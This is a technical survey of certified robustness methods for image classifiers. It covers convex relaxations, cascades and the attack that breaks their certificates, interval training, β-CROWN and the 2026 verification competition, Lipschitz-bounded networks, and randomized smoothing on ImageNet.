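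The triangle terms add up only the negative weights, so they need one more step. The negative part of a number v has size (|v| − v)/2. Cauchy noise estimates the sum of |v|, and one ordinary pass gives the sum of v exactly.

Most of the experiments used 50 random vectors. The typical error of the median is then about 22% of the true value, by the large-sample formula of Li, Hastie and Church. With 20 vectors or fewer, the median is also noticeably too high on average.

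### Estimates for training, exact bounds for proofs

An estimate of Σ|gᵢ| that is sometimes too low cannot support a proof, because an underestimate makes the calculated margin too high, and the method could then certify an image that has an adversarial example. Such errors matter less in training, which takes thousands of small steps and needs only a roughly correct gradient direction. Wong and colleagues could return to the exact bound for their certificates, because testing does not require storing the intermediate results used to compute gradients in training.

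For networks where even that is impossible, Wong and colleagues described a bound that holds with high probability. It replaces the median with a geometric mean, for which Li, Hastie and Church had proved limits on the chance of a large error. The bound must hold for all the estimates at once, and the small MNIST network has 6,572. They calculated that taking the largest of ten estimates, each from 200 random vectors, and enlarging it by about 28% would keep the total chance of failure at 1%.

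In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while random projections handled 4.2 million units in under a second. The small MNIST network had previously taken hours and several gigabytes of memory to train. With ten random vectors, a pass through the training data took less than a minute and used under 700 megabytes. At ε = 0.1, this network's certified error was slightly higher after training with 50 random vectors (4.99%) than with exact bounds (4.48%).

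Despite its linear growth, the method is still slow. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, timed it on another small MNIST network. One pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with Wong and colleagues' method, 80 times as long as standard training. They could not get it to run on their own largest network, which had 230,000 hidden units. The method's random estimates are also noisy, so *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020), which adds further penalties to the same training code, phases them in over 20 passes through the data.

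### Results for single networks

Wong and colleagues trained networks of three designs on each dataset. The smallest was the one from the earlier paper.

| Dataset | Network | Hidden units | Parameters | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small | 4,804 | 166,406 | 74 |
| MNIST | Large | 28,064 | 1,974,762 | 667 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 82,536 | 3,254,562 | 2,174 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small | 6,244 | 214,918 | 48 |
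| CIFAR-10 | Large | 62,464 | 2,466,858 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 107,496 | 4,214,850 | 1,685 |

Training ran for 60 passes and took about 28 hours for the CIFAR-10 ResNet. This network had 22 times as many hidden units as the earlier MNIST network but was still far from ImageNet scale. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that their experiments stopped at CIFAR-10, writing, "We fully realize the irony of a paper with 'scaling' in the title". They added that their networks were more than ten times larger than any previously certified this way.

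The following results are for single networks and ℓ∞ balls.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Large | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | ResNet | 31.72% | 46.11% |
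| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The advance was clearest on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the best earlier certified error was 80%. On MNIST at 0.1, certified error fell from Wong and Kolter's 5.82% to 3.67%. The same small network with the same exact bound now reached 4.48%, presumably because of better training settings, so only part of the gain came from scale.

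The results were poor at 8/255, the radius that most empirical work used. The certified ResNet misclassified 71% of unaltered images, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error of 53% even under the best attacks of the time. The ResNet's guarantee was stronger because it held against every attack within the radius, but it covered only about one test image in five.

Loose proofs account for only a small part of the certified error. Tjeng and colleagues ran their complete verifier on a ResNet of this design, trained with the same method for 8/255. Its true worst-case error was between 77.29% and 77.60%, while the relaxation gave 78.52%. Almost every image without a certificate either had an adversarial example or was misclassified from the start. The gap was somewhat larger for the small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where the true error was about 50% and the certified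 error was 53.59%.

Wong and colleagues also certified robustness to perturbations within ℓ2 balls, using normal instead of Cauchy random numbers. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the ResNet had a certified error of 48.04% and a clean error of 38.80%.

### The bound as a regularizer

Training on the bound had made the networks easy to verify but worse at classifying. Wong and colleagues traced this to the term ε·Σ|gᵢ|. In a network with one hidden layer, g is a product of the weight matrices and the ReLU slopes, so the term penalizes large weights, and the penalty grows with ε. Statisticians use penalties on absolute values to simplify models, because they shrink small weights as strongly as large ones and so drive many to exactly zero. In these networks, the penalty zeroed so many weights and whole convolutional filters that much of the network went unused.

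This partly explains why larger networks helped so little. At 2/255, the ResNet improved on the large network by only half a percentage point. At 8/255, the large network did worse than the small one on both measures, even though it had ten times as many hidden units.

In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues observed the effect during training. They tracked the size of the second-layer weights in a small MNIST network as they raised ε steadily from 0 to 0.3. With Wong and colleagues' method, the weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank slightly while the certified error began to climb. With their own method, which combines two kinds of bound, the weights kept growing and the error rose little. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that the relaxation over-regularizes networks, especially at large radii.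 The experiment is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, because the two methods differ in more than the size of the penalty.

Later increases in network size did not solve the problem either. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) trained a network with 967,000 hidden units for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using bounds that took less computation. They certified 21.9% of test images, almost exactly the share that Wong and colleagues had certified with a ninth as many units.

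### Cascades and their invalid certificates

Wong and colleagues tried to make up for the lost capacity by training several networks in sequence. The first trains on all the images, and each later network trains only on those that none of the earlier ones could certify. To classify a new image, one runs the networks in the same order and returns the first certified prediction.

A cascade of ResNets reduced the reported certified error on CIFAR-10 from 46.11% to 36.41% at 2/255, and from 78.22% to 70.95% at 8/255. The clean error at 2/255 rose from 31.72% to 35.93%, which the researchers expected because a cascade brings the clean and certified errors closer together. On MNIST at 0.1, a cascade of small networks reached a certified error of 3.13%.

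These certified figures are not valid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, also at Carnegie Mellon, proved that a cascade can certify an image that has an adversarial example, even if every network in it has a sound certificate. Take a cascade of two networks and an image x of a cat:

1. At x, the first network leans towards "dog" but cannot certify it. The second certifies "cat", so the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate.
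2. An attacker moves to a nearby image x′, within the permitted radius, where the first network can certify "dog".
3. The cascade now returns "dog". The second network would still answer "cat", as its certificate promised, but the cascade never consults it.

The certificate covers one network's prediction and says nothing about which network will make the decision.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this principle and tried it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. The table gives some of the results for ℓ∞ balls, as shares of all test images. (The figures for the released networks differ slightly from the published ones.)

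| Cascade of large networks | Best single network, certified accuracy | Cascade, supposed certified accuracy | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 95.55% | 96.27% | 13.27% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 58.02% | 65.50% | 9.65% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |

The attack severely reduced the cascades' accuracy on MNIST, where using one network would have been far safer. It had less effect on CIFAR-10, where the cascades' accuracy under attack stayed above the best single network's certified accuracy, though the cascades still have no guarantee. Mangal and colleagues could not test the ResNet cascades behind the 36.41% and 70.95% figures because the public release contained only one network for each. The proof still applies to those cascades, so the valid certified errors for the 2018 method are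 those of the single networks, 46.11% and 78.22%.

Mangal and colleagues proposed a sound alternative in which all the networks vote. The ensemble certifies its answer only if the certified votes for it outnumber the certified votes for any other answer plus all the uncertified votes, since an attacker might switch every uncertified vote to that other answer. The networks must then agree on many images but still make different mistakes. In first experiments on realistic data, Mangal and colleagues found it hard to improve on a single network this way.

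## Why tighter relaxations did not win

By the end of 2018, convex relaxation gave useful certificates almost only for networks trained on its own bound. Tightening the relaxation did not solve this, because the best possible relaxation of the usual kind turned out to be only modestly tighter than Wong and Kolter's, and training on tighter bounds often produced worse networks. Most researchers in this area now train with a loose bound and verify the trained network with an exact search.

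### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that most fast verifiers of the time were variants of one method, which encloses each activation function separately in a convex region, as Wong and Kolter did with their triangles. Since the triangle is the tightest such region for a ReLU, no verifier in this family can prove a tighter bound than the exact minimum of the linear program. Solving the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem does not improve the bound either, because it has the same optimum as the linear program.

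Wong and Kolter's method falls short of this ceiling because it fixes the slopes by a rule instead of optimizing them. If that shortcut caused most of the looseness, a better solver would fix it. To test this, Salman and colleagues computed the ceiling itself by solving linear programs for the lowest and highest input of every hidden unit, layer by layer, and then one for every wrong class. The roughly 100 million programs took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines.

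The table gives some of their error rates for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each.

| Training | ε | Clean error | PGD error | True worst-case error | Best layer-wise relaxation | Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
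| On the bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

(The ranges reflect images that the exact solver could not settle within an hour.)

For the network trained on PGD attacks, the gap between Wong and Kolter's bound and the PGD error is 55 percentage points, and the best relaxation narrows it by fewer than 10. That relaxation still fails to certify at least 27% of the test images that the exact solver proved safe. For the networks trained on the bound, the gap was already small. The best relaxation closes nearly all of it for the ε = 0.3 network, but that network misclassifies 39% of unaltered digits.

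Salman and colleagues also estimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the distance at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the distance that the relaxations could certify. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. The sample was small, but the gap appeared across many networks.

Part of the remaining looseness has the same cause as in the earlier two-unit example. However, the barrier applies only to this family of methods. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one unit at a time, but its relaxation uses the separate inputs to the unit's weighted sum, while the triangle uses only the sum. A fast algorithm based on this relaxation exceeded the barrier's limit.

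Salman and colleagues also pointed out that the barrier need not matter for training. Training with a loose bound can change the network until the bound is accurate for it, and a method from 2018 had already used this effect.

### Training with intervals

Interval bound propagation stores a midpoint c and a half-width r for each unit. A layer with weights W and constants b turns them into

c′ = Wc + b,  r′ = |W|r

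where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU then acts on both ends of each interval. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On an ordinary network the intervals soon become too wide to be useful, because every layer adds up the worst cases of all its inputs.

Gowal and colleagues found that training could keep the intervals narrow if it began gently. They started with the ordinary loss and raised ε slowly from zero, over as many as several hundred passes through the data. Meanwhile they shifted the weight from one loss to the other:

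κ · (loss on the clean image) + (1 − κ) · (interval bound on the worst-case loss)

with κ falling from 1. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their certified error with this loss was 73.52%, against 78.22% for the best single network of Wong and colleagues. They had published a better figure, 68.44%, but Zhang and colleagues learned from them that it required an additional loss on PGD attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear relaxation, CROWN, only for the final margin, so it doesn't need a separate backward pass for each hidden layer. During training, it can move gradually from the combined bound to plain intervals. In their experiments, it had lower clean and certified error than the other interval methods.

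The relaxations that gave the best certificates for a trained network did not produce the best networks when used for training. This was puzzling because training is supposed to minimize the true worst-case loss, and a tighter upper bound is closer to that loss.

### Continuity and sensitivity

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović et al., 2021) argued that a relaxation's tightness is only one of the properties that matter in training. Each training step follows the gradient of the bound, and that gradient is unreliable if the bound jumps or bends sharply near the current weights.

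A tiny change in a network's weights can cause a large change in CROWN's bound. CROWN bounds a ReLU from below with a line of slope 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the ReLU. If a unit's input lies between −1 and u, raising u from 0.99 to 1.01 switches the slope from 0 to 1 and drops the lower bound on the unit's output from 0 to −1. Interval bounds have no such jumps, because for an input between ℓ and u they are max(0, ℓ) and max(0, u), which vary continuously.

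The DeepZ relaxation, which Salman and colleagues showed gives the same numbers as Wong and Kolter's method, is continuous but can be highly sensitive to the weights. Its slope is u/(u − ℓ). For a unit with bounds ℓ = −0.01 and u = 0.01, the slope is 0.5, and adding 0.01 to the input doubles the slope to 1. With bounds −1 and 1, the same shift changes the slope only to 0.505. Each layer's slopes affect the next layer's bounds, so these changes can compound with depth.

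Jovanović and colleagues tested the idea by varying the weights of a five-layer MNIST network and tracking the bounds. CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations. When they followed the bounds during certified training, DeepZ became highly sensitive very early, which they concluded explains its poor results.

The evidence supports that explanation but does not rule out another, since the relaxations also differ in how strongly they regularize the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* offers another test. It used an automated search to tune, among other settings, how much of CROWN-IBP's tighter bound remained at the end of training. On CIFAR-10, the best networks kept more of the tighter bound at 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. Tightness is therefore not harmful in itself. At a larger radius, more ReLUs could be either active or inactive,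 so the bound can jump in more places, but over-regularization also grows with the radius. Either could explain the result.

More recent methods train on quantities that are not upper bounds. SABR finds an adversarial example with PGD and propagates intervals for a small box around it, which covers only part of the perturbation set. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the interval bound and the loss under a PGD attack. Giving more weight to the attack generally improves clean accuracy but makes the network harder to verify. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, such mixed losses produce the best certified networks for ℓ∞ balls. Training with them gives no guarantee, so these methods rely on a stronger verifier to certify the network afterwards.

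### Branch and bound

The stronger verifiers use branch and bound, which works as follows:

1. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, the image is certified.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU whose input a can have either sign, and split the problem into the cases a ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its triangle disappears.
3. Compute a new bound for each case. Drop every case with a positive bound and split the others again.
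4. Stop when no cases remain, which proves robustness, or when the search finds an adversarial example.

The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but in practice good bounds eliminate most of them before the search reaches them. The search also continues only where the relaxation is too loose. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining cases is still a valid bound for the whole problem.

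The total time depends heavily on how long each bound takes to compute. The backward pass of Wong and Kolter or CROWN is fast, but at first it could use only part of the information in a split. When a split assumed a ≥ 0, the pass could replace the ReLU with a straight line, but it could not exclude the images that violate that assumption. A linear-programming solver can exclude them, but it is much slower.

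### β-CROWN

*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which Kolter co-authored, solved this problem with multipliers. Suppose a case requires a ≥ 0, and choose any number β ≥ 0. Then β·a is never negative in that case, so

margin ≥ margin − β·a

One can now minimize the right-hand side over the entire perturbation set and ignore the split. For the case a ≤ 0, the method adds β·a instead. In both cases, β only adjusts the weight that the backward pass already assigns to a. As with the dual of Wong and Kolter, every permitted multiplier gives a valid proof.

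Take two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Let a = x₁ + x₂, and let the margin be 0.5 + x₁ + x₂. When a ≥ 0, the margin is at least 0.5. A bound that ignores the split gives −1.5. With the multiplier, the bound is

0.5 − 2·|1 − β|

At β = 1 this equals 0.5, the exact answer, and any β strictly between 0.75 and 1.25 is enough for a proof.

The software finds good values by gradient ascent. It also optimizes the slopes α of the lower lines, which Wong and Kolter had held fixed. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once. β-CROWN was up to about a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. When stopped early, it verified more images than semidefinite relaxations did, in about a thousandth of the time.

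### The verification competition

The resulting program, α,β-CROWN, won the annual neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, in 2021 and has won every edition since. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, who co-authored the barrier study and CROWN-IBP, advises the team.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, held in July 2026 with 13 programs. A program earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first in both tracks. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organizers counted one result against it as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

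Vibecheck came second in both tracks and settled 3,108 problems in the main one. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It uses the same main techniques, including optimized slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

One entry, SuperSimple, gives an idea of how much branching contributes, because it runs a PGD attack followed by optimized bound propagation without splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

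The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, and in some of these the attacker could change just one pixel. The image-recognition transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the perturbation radius for them was 1/255. The size of the network one can verify therefore depends greatly on the perturbation set and on how the network was trained.

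### Certified accuracy in 2026

For one of the competition's benchmarks, Kaulen trained seven-layer convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares these networks with the single ResNets that Wong and colleagues certified in 2018.

| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided at the time limit |
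|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 68.28% | 53.89% | – |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 8/255 | Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 28.67% | 21.78% | – |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP, 2026 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

These are among the best results for ordinary ReLU networks. Clean accuracy at 8/255 has doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the test images still lack a certificate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* found that progress at this radius had stalled. With careful tuning, plain interval training, a method from 2018, was still among the best when clean accuracy was the priority.

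At a radius of 2/255, verification has become an obstacle. A wider version of the network had higher clean accuracy, 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, because verification was inconclusive for 14.33% of the images. The wider network may be at least as robust as the smaller one, but proving this takes too long. Verifying a selection of MTL-IBP networks at this radius took 1,311 hours in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the best networks.

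Published figures in this field also tend to be too high because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* chose the settings again using separate validation images, test results were worse in every comparison.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

At 8/255, networks of a different kind do better, according to *Learning Better Certified Models*. Their designers limit how fast the output can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. With ℓ2 distances, the gap between two logits then changes by at most √2·L·d. If the top logit leads the runner-up by m, the prediction is therefore certain to hold for every change shorter than

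m / (√2·L)

The certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network, with no relaxation or search for each image.

Keeping L small is hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but 20 layers with a constant of 1.5 each give an L of about 3,300, which makes the certified radius negligible. The layers therefore need constants close to 1, which restricts what the network can learn.

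Matt Fredrikson's group at Carnegie Mellon has worked on this restriction for several years. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) introduced LiResNet, a residual network whose skip connections bypass only linear operations. Each such block is therefore linear, so its Lipschitz constant can be estimated directly instead of through a loose sum. With LiResNet, the group obtained the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) set out from the fact that deterministic methods still clearly trailed randomized smoothing, and that nobody had established whether this gap reflected a fundamental limit of deterministic certification. It improved the results further, partly with larger networks.

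The group has since trained much larger networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) keep weight matrices orthogonal, so multiplying by them preserves lengths. Training moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, and spatial shifts replace convolutions. Their ImageNet networks have one to two billion parameters, hundreds of times as many as Wong and colleagues' largest network. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

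## Certifying by majority vote under Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier using only the network's predictions, whereas convex relaxation, branch and bound and Lipschitz designs depend on the network's internal computations. Those methods need new mathematics for a new kind of layer and much more computation for a larger network. Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common prediction. The size of the majority determines a radius within which no perturbation can change the result. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues derived the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the majority alone, and used it to certify classifiers for full-size ImageNet images.

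### The smoothed classifier

The method starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a second one from it, the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f(x + noise) is most likely to return

Gaussian noise adds to each number in the image a separate random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The value of σ is the same for all images.

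The smoothed classifier's prediction at x depends on what f returns across a cloud of points around x. A perturbation moves the centre of this cloud, but if the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely and the vote shares barely change.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On an ImageNet picture with σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while Cohen and colleagues report results only for radii up to 3. They suggest that the noise "drowns out" the attacker's change.

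### Two earlier guarantees

The method predates the work of Cohen and colleagues. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof that such a vote is robust. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation on a database so that its output reveals little about any single record. It guarantees that a small change to the database can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor plus a small constant. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. A small perturbation can then change each class's expected score only this much, so it cannot overturn a large enough lead. They called their defence PixelDP and tested it on Google's Inception network for ImageNet, a scale that no certified defence had reached before.

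Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger radius with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their argument has three steps:

1. The divergence between the noise clouds around the original and the perturbed image is proportional to the square of the perturbation's length divided by σ.
2. Running a classifier on both clouds cannot increase this divergence.
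3. Changing the winning class requires a minimum divergence, which depends on the vote shares of the top two classes.

A perturbation too short to produce this minimum therefore cannot change the winner.

Both guarantees are valid, but they certify smaller radii than they could. If the top class gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%, the formula of Lecuyer and colleagues certifies a radius of 0.55σ, that of Li and colleagues 1.91σ, and that of Cohen and colleagues 2.33σ.

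### The certified radius

Let A be the class that f is most likely to return for noisy copies of x. The theorem uses four quantities:

- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- pA is the probability that f returns A for a noisy copy of x, or any lower bound on it.
- pB is the probability of the runner-up class, or any upper bound on it.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

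The smoothed classifier then returns A for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

With pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, R is 1.06σ. With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(pA)

and pA = 0.8 gives 0.84σ.

The theorem makes no assumption about f, which can be a network of any size and design, or even a random procedure. But f must classify noisy images well, or pA will be too small to certify anything. Choosing σ is a compromise because doubling it doubles the radius for a given pA, but more noise makes the images harder to recognise and lowers pA.

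The formula is still in use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) takes it as the starting point for its theory of smoothing.

### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

The proof is easiest with two classes. Suppose f returns A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. Nothing else is known about f, so the proof has to cover every classifier with this vote share at x. The worst case is the one that gives A the fewest votes at x + δ.

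Picture the set of points that f labels A. This set must have probability pA under the noise cloud around x, and the worst f chooses it to have as little probability as possible under the cloud around x + δ. What matters for each point z is the ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's, which is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. It is smallest for points far back, on the side away from the attacker's move. The worst f therefore labels these points A first and moves forward until it has used up the probability pA. The result is a half-space, bounded by a flat surface at right angles to δ.

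The half-space is the worst case for A. Any other set with the same probability at x must replace part of the half-space with an equally probable region beyond the boundary, where the ratio is higher, and this gives A more votes at x + δ. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which identifies the most powerful test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

How much a shift in the input lowers class A's share of the vote depends on where the classifier f returns A. Suppose the input is the number x = 0, the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, and the input shifts by δ = 1. If f returns A for every number up to 0.84, A's share, pA, falls from 80% to 44%. If f returns A only for numbers between −1.28 and 1.28, pA also starts at 80% but falls to 60%.

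The rest is a calculation along the direction of δ. The half-space ends at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) in front of x, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖ closer to that edge. The share of votes for A becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(pA).

With more than two classes, the proof adds a second half-space for the runner-up, B, containing the points farthest in the direction of δ. Under a perturbation δ, A's share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), and B's is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds are equal when ‖δ‖ = R, which explains the factor of one half in the formula.

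As Cohen and colleagues note, two other groups soon proved a more general result. It implies that Φ⁻¹ of any class's vote share is a Lipschitz function of the image, with constant 1/σ. This bound comes from the noise alone, so the base network needs none of the weight restrictions used in Lipschitz-bounded networks.

The proof requires the vote to include every noisy copy. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) considers a system that discards nine out of ten noisy copies before the vote. If 90% of the remaining copies are classified as A, the probability that a copy is kept and classified as A may be only 0.09. The theorem limits how fast this joint probability can change, but a perturbation may also change which copies are kept. Putting 0.9 into the formula can therefore give a radius that is too large. Using the joint probabilities still gives a valid certificate.

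### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also proved that their guarantee is tight. For every perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the given vote shares at x but produces a smoothed classifier that changes its prediction. A method that uses only pA and pB therefore cannot certify robustness to any perturbation longer than R.

The smoothed classifier can keep the same prediction beyond R. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, R is exact, because smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and R equals the distance from x to the boundary between the classes. For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than the true radius. For example, suppose σ = 1 and f classifies single numbers, returning B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, A gets about 55% of the votes, so R is only 0.12. Moving away from 0 in either direction gives A even more votes, so the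 smoothed classifier returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues tested how large the gap is in practice by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a form of PGD that averaged each gradient over 1,000 noisy copies. For images certified at radius R, the attack succeeded 17% of the time within 1.5R and 53% within 2R, so about half the images have a true radius below 2R. The others may be more robust, or the attack may have been too weak. It maximized the average loss instead of the number of wrong votes, and the researchers did not present it as a strong attack on smoothing.

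Certifying a larger radius requires more information about f than its vote shares at x.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to classify an image and another to certify it, each with a permitted failure probability α, usually set to 0.001.

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of x and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split between them. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. If 100 votes all go to two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs a split of at least 67 to 33 to return a class.

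CERTIFY needs many more samples:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as a guess for A.
2. Run f on a large number n of new noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on pA that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(pA), using the bound for pA. Otherwise abstain.

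The second step uses new samples because a class may win the first round partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would then overstate its share. If the guess is wrong, that class will usually not get a majority of the new votes, and CERTIFY will abstain.

The fourth step treats all votes for other classes as if they went to a single runner-up. This is always safe because pB cannot exceed 1 − pA. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to one class, so 1 − pA is usually close to pB.

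Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The observed share is 0.99, but the true pA could be slightly lower. The lower bound, about 0.989, is the value of pA at which 99,000 or more votes would occur with probability 0.001. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. Knowing that pA was exactly 0.99 would raise the radius only to 1.16. With 990 votes out of 1,000, however, the lower bound would be about 0.976 and the radius 0.99.

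The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If the true share is pA, the probability that all n votes agree is pA raised to the power n. After a unanimous vote, the lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for 100,000 votes. This gives a radius of 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class for every image. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

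### Training and results on ImageNet

A network trained only on clean images performs poorly under heavy noise, so Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer and colleagues in adding Gaussian noise to the training images. This doesn't require generating attacks or computing bounds, so training takes about as much computation as usual. The noise level should match the σ used for voting. In their tests, any mismatch lowered certified accuracy, and too little training noise appeared to be worse than too much.

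Their base classifier for ImageNet was ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. It has about 25 million parameters, roughly six times as many as the largest network Wong and colleagues had certified. Training took about three days on four graphics cards. The table gives the share of images that CERTIFY classified correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius at least as large as the one stated.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
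|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The zeros come from the ceiling of 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for the first row and 1.9 for the second. (A summary table in the paper pairs the 19% at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. That σ cannot certify a radius of 2.0, and the full results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1, with a clean accuracy of 44%.)

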